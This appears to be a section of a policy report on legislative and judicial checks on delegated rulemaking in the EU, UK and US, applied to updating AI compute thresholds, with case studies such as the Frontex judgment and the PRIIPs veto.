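Published meeting logs let outsiders see who tried to influence a rule, but only a legislature or a court can stop the rule. Legislatures in the EU and the UK can veto many delegated rules but almost never do. Courts are a more serious threat to a regulator that exceeds its powers. Neither helps much when a regulator doesn't use a power it has, as has happened with the EU's compute threshold.

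### What only the EU legislature may decide

Article 290, the treaty article on delegated acts, reserves the "essential elements" of a subject to the legislature. In 2001 the Lamfalussy committee noted that nobody had defined "essential". A dispute over border patrols at sea, which began under the older treaty rules, later led to a partial definition.

The EU's border control law allowed secondary rules to set "additional measures" on surveillance. In April 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules for sea patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. These rules let border guards stop, search and seize ships, and take the people found aboard to a country outside the EU. A second set of rules, labelled as non-binding guidelines, covered rescues and where to land the people rescued. The European Parliament could have vetoed the measure but did not, and it sued in July.

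The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012) annulled the whole measure, rejecting the Council's argument that Parliament should have used its veto if it doubted that the rules were legal. The judges held that deciding what border guards may do to people requires "political choices" between conflicting interests, which only the legislature may make. They also held that the guards' powers could interfere so seriously with fundamental rights that the legislature had to be involved. Calling some of the rules guidelines made no difference, because every patrol's operational plan had to include them.

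The judges also held that courts, not the legislature, decide which elements are essential, using objective factors. Parliament and the Council explicitly empowered the Commission to change the AI Act's compute threshold, but under this judgment a particular change could still be unlawful. Choosing a threshold means weighing public safety against developers' costs, which looks much like a political choice. The Commission could reply that legislators already made that choice when they defined which capabilities to cover and told it to follow the state of the art.

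A court would probably accept raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations on that basis. Lowering it to 10²² would be riskier, because it would extend the duties to universities and small firms that the Act's strictest rules were not designed for. A delegated act that gave officials a new power to seize a developer's servers would most resemble the border case.

The lawsuit over the Frontex sea borders rules took almost 26 months. To avoid disrupting the patrols, the judges kept the annulled rules in force until the EU replaced them. Migrants at Sea's *EU Court of Justice Annuls Frontex Sea Borders Rule* (2012) noted that the Commission planned to propose new legislation in early 2013. If a court treated an AI rule the same way, the public would not lose its protection immediately, but a developer could spend years complying with a rule that was never lawful.

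### Could the EU give an AI agency binding powers?

The EU faces a further limit if it wants to give power to an agency outside the Commission. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution could not hand wide discretionary powers to an outside body. In *Romano* (1981), it added that such bodies could not make general rules. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014) gives two reasons for this case law: agencies with such powers would upset the balance between the EU's institutions, and courts might be unable to review what the agencies did. Partly for this reason, ESMA drafts technical standards but the Commission adopts them.

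The UK relied on both cases in May 2012, when it challenged ESMA's emergency power over short selling. It argued that the power gave ESMA a very large measure of political discretion. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the challenge about 20 months later, finding in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) that the power was "precisely delineated" and open to judicial review. The judges relied on the conditions attached to the power, such as the three-monthly review, and on the Commission's power to specify, by delegated act, what counted as a threat.

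Lawyers disagree about how much the ESMA judgment changed the law. According to *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019), the court made the Meroni doctrine more flexible and superseded Romano. A narrower reading, published on European Law Blog, is that the court found ESMA's power satisfied both cases because it was executive and clearly defined. An agency could write general rules under the first reading if the legislature limited them carefully, but under the second it could do little more than apply conditions that someone else had set.

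On either reading, the EU could probably let an AI agency suspend a dangerous model for three months, provided the law specified the danger, the evidence and the consultation required. It would have much more trouble letting the agency choose a compute threshold freely. An indexed threshold would be easier to defend because the agency would calculate the number instead of choosing it. The law would still need rules on which test results the agency could exclude.

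The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Meroni doctrine doesn't restrict it. If the EU replaced it with an independent agency to gain expertise, the Commission would probably still have to adopt the agency's rules, as it does ESMA's, so every update would need an extra step.

### How often the EU's legislators object

Between December 2009, when Article 290 took effect, and June 2024, the European Parliament objected to 16 of the 1,713 delegated acts it received, or just under 1%. In the last of its three terms in that period, it also voted down 15 motions to object. The Council objects even less often. *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (Kaeding and Stack, 2016) found that the Council had vetoed only two delegated acts by 2016, along with 12 measures under an older procedure.

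An objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, so being absent has the same effect as voting against it. In the Council, an objection needs a qualified majority. Members of Parliament also have to understand a technical text and get a motion through committee before the deadline. But Parliament has rejected a rule about as technical as a compute threshold. In April 2024 it voted 388 to 188 against a new definition of "engineered nanomaterials" in food law, according to Parltrack's *Definition of 'engineered nanomaterials'*.

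The number of delegated acts sent to the European Parliament rose from 166 in the term that ended in 2014 to 646 in the next term and 901 in the one after, or about 15 a month. If each had stayed open to objection for three months, members would have had about 45 to consider at any time. The roughly 430 financial measures that the EU mandated in that last term would add about seven a month if the European Commission spread them over five years, though some are implementing acts. The Commission cited the demands on legislators when it shelved 115 of these measures. It later reported that it had given lower priority to 30% of the delegated and implementing acts due in 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

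Parliament may have control over delegated acts even if it rarely vetoes them. Kaeding and Stack argue that the Commission dislikes public defeats, so it tends to anticipate Parliament's demands or give way to them in private. They draw on the experience of the US Congress, which had a similar veto for nearly 50 years and seldom used it before the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. The explanation is plausible, but vetoes would also be rare if hardly anyone read the acts. Private negotiations leave few records and, as Kaeding and Stack acknowledge, could also help interest groups win concessions by lobbying legislators behind the scenes.

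Parliament has no veto over implementing acts. It passed 50 resolutions between 2019 and 2024 stating that an implementing measure exceeded the Commission's powers, and the Commission was free to ignore them all. In 2017, the Commission renewed its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate despite Parliament's objection. The enforcement rules for general-purpose AI models are also an implementing act, so Parliament could not have blocked them, although they govern how the Commission investigates and fines developers.

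### The veto on investor information

Flynn reports in *European Parliament overwhelmingly backs last-minute rejection of PRIIPs KID standards* that the European Parliament first vetoed a regulatory technical standard in September 2016. PRIIPs are packaged investments sold to the public, such as funds and some insurance policies. A 2014 EU law required sellers to give each buyer a short document of key facts, and left the method for calculating possible future returns to a technical standard.

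The Commission adopted the standard on 30 June 2016. Parliament's economic committee opposed it on 1 September by 55 votes to none, with three abstentions, as *MEPs' revolt threatens structured products reforms* reports. The full Parliament rejected it on 14 September by 602 votes to 4.

Members of the European Parliament objected that the method could hide losses. According to the Parliament's *Presentation, content, review and revision of key information documents* (2016), some products had regularly lost money over the recommended holding period. Under the standard, the document for such a product might not show a loss even in the adverse scenario. The law required the information to be "accurate, fair, clear and not misleading", so this was a serious error, and others could check it.

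The vote came 76 days after the Commission adopted the standard, but only 108 days before the law was due to apply. A corrected version would have faced another three-month objection period, so the Commission would have had to adopt it by about the end of September to meet the date, unless Parliament and the Council waived the wait. If the corrected standard came too late, firms would have had to produce the documents without an agreed method. Parliament therefore asked the Commission to consider postponing the whole law.

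The insurance industry, which would have had to produce many of the documents, welcomed the rejection in Insurance Europe's *European Parliament vote to reject PRIIPs RTS welcomed* (2016). An investors' group was more worried about a possible delay, which European Investors' *EP rejects technical rules on KID for PRIIPs* (2016) called "a real slap in the face for investor protection".

Parliament was probably right to object, because a document that hides losses may be worse for a saver than no document. But Parliament could reject the standard, not correct its method, so any improvement depended on the Commission's next draft. Members might have avoided most of the delay by raising the problem before June.

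A veto on a new AI threshold, by contrast, would leave the old one in force. Suppose Parliament rejected a new threshold on the last day of the objection period, the Commission took three months to write another, and the replacement then went through its own three-month objection period. The update would apply six months late.

### Sixteen rejections in Britain

The UK Parliament has rejected 16 of more than 169,000 statutory instruments since 1950, 11 in the House of Commons and five in the Lords, according to a Hansard Society count that the House of Lords Constitution Committee repeated in 2018. That is about 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of the European Parliament's rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because many British instruments never go before Parliament. But even if only two in five did, the EU's rate would still be almost 40 times as high.

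Under the negative procedure, an instrument becomes or remains law unless either House votes to annul it within 40 days. MPs usually need the government to schedule a debate, and the government has little reason to help them defeat its own rule. Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* notes that the Commons last annulled an instrument this way in 1979. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve the instrument.

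In *The Legislative Process*, the UK Parliament's Constitution Committee concluded that Parliament was doing "little more than rubber-stamping" secondary rules, and called this constitutionally unacceptable. But like the EU figures, the UK count leaves out cases where Parliament got its way without formally rejecting a rule. In 2015, for example, the Lords voted to delay regulations on tax credits until the government had commissioned an independent analysis and arranged protection for the people affected, and the government abandoned the regulations.

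Two of Britain's other procedures could suit AI thresholds. A "made affirmative" instrument can take effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it within a set time. A regulator could then respond quickly to a dangerous capability, and Parliament would still vote on the change. Under the second procedure, a minister needs Parliament's approval only the first time they use a power. Members could debate a threshold's purpose once and let later updates through more easily. The committee warned that a later use might be as far-reaching as the first, so a law that uses this procedure should limit how far each update can move the threshold.

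### American courts and an explicit grant of power

Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has had to pass a law to overturn an agency's rule, and the president can veto that law. Courts are therefore the more immediate check on American agencies.

For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges must use their independent judgment on whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to the agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

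The end of Chevron deference matters less when Congress has clearly given the agency discretion. Chevron never concerned an agency's power to set standards under expressly delegated discretion, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). CAELP's *Administrative Law After Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also says that Congress can still delegate discretion. Courts then check whether the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and acted reasonably.

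A court is much less likely to strike down an agency's update if the statute explicitly gives the agency power to make it. Suppose a statute regulates "advanced AI models" without defining them, and an agency decides that the phrase covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A court would decide for itself what "advanced" means, and the agency might have to defend its reading again each time it changed the number. If the statute instead told the agency to set a compute threshold and revise it every year, the court would mainly ask whether the agency had good reasons for its choice. The agency would still have to stay within the terms of that power. The FRONTIER Act as introduced, for example, allows only increases to the threshold, so an official who lowered it would almost certainly lose in court.

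The major questions doctrine is a further reason for Congress to be explicit. Under it, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic or political significance. In 2022, in West Virginia v. EPA, the Supreme Court used the doctrine to limit how the Environmental Protection Agency could regulate power plants. The doctrine would be an obvious ground for challenging an agency that stretched an old consumer protection law into a licensing system for frontier models. The agency would be in a far stronger position if it were adjusting a threshold under a law written for that purpose.

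A court can also strike down a statute that delegates power to an agency without giving it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has done so only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that 2025 case, opponents challenged the charges that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telecommunications companies to pay for universal service. The Court upheld the charges by six votes to three, finding that Congress had sufficiently guided and constrained the FCC's discretion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*.

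An AI law that specified which harms an agency must prevent and which evidence it must consider would very likely pass this test. In the same case, the FCC relied on a private company to help run the scheme, but the court noted that the company gave only non-binding advice and the FCC made all the decisions. A law that let private verifiers set binding requirements for AI developers, with no official able to overrule them, would be easier to challenge.

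Loper Bright interprets a federal statute, so New York's own courts will decide how much weight to give the state AI office's reading of the RAISE Act.

### Which controls cost time

The table compares how long each control would hold up a new compute threshold.

| Control | Delay before the new threshold applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Objection period under the AI Act | 3 months, or 6 if Parliament or the Council extends it | Legislators rarely object |
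| Court challenge | None, unless a court suspends the rule | EU judgments took 20 and 26 months in the two cases above |
| Approval after the rule takes effect | None | Developers may prepare for a rule that lapses |
| Access to drafts, and hearings while officials write | Little or none | Legislators have to turn up |
| Published reasons | A few days' work | Reasons alone don't stop a bad rule |
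| Expiry or withdrawal of the power | None | The last threshold stays in force and goes out of date |

The objection period is the most burdensome control for what it achieves. The old threshold stays in force for at least three more months as it goes further out of date, and more than 99% of delegated acts get through anyway. Parliament agreed to end the wait early for 36 delegated acts between 2019 and 2024, but it complains that the procedure is cumbersome because it involves three layers of decision-making. The wait gives Parliament its leverage in private talks, so abolishing it would probably weaken the less burdensome controls too. Letting small changes apply immediately, with a right to reverse them, would keep most of that leverage.

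Critics of American rulemaking blame the fear of lawsuits for the extra preparation agencies do, a less visible burden of litigation. A clear mandate reduces this burden because it leaves less to argue about.

Legislators could make more use of the easiest control, their right to see drafts early and send experts to the Commission's meetings. Parliament rarely sends anyone, and when it does, it sends committee staff. A member who spots a mistake in a draft can get it corrected in weeks, whereas Parliament objected to the PRIIPs rules so late that it had to ask for the law itself to be postponed.

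All these controls work best against a regulator that does too much. Parliament and the Council can withdraw the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time, but that would only freeze the threshold at 10²⁵. They could sue the Commission for failing to act, but the AI Act requires an update only "when necessary", and a deadline would be much easier for a court to enforce. If the Act required the Commission to publish, every six months, its reasons for changing the threshold or leaving it alone, legislators could question officials about those reasons, and a court would have something to review.
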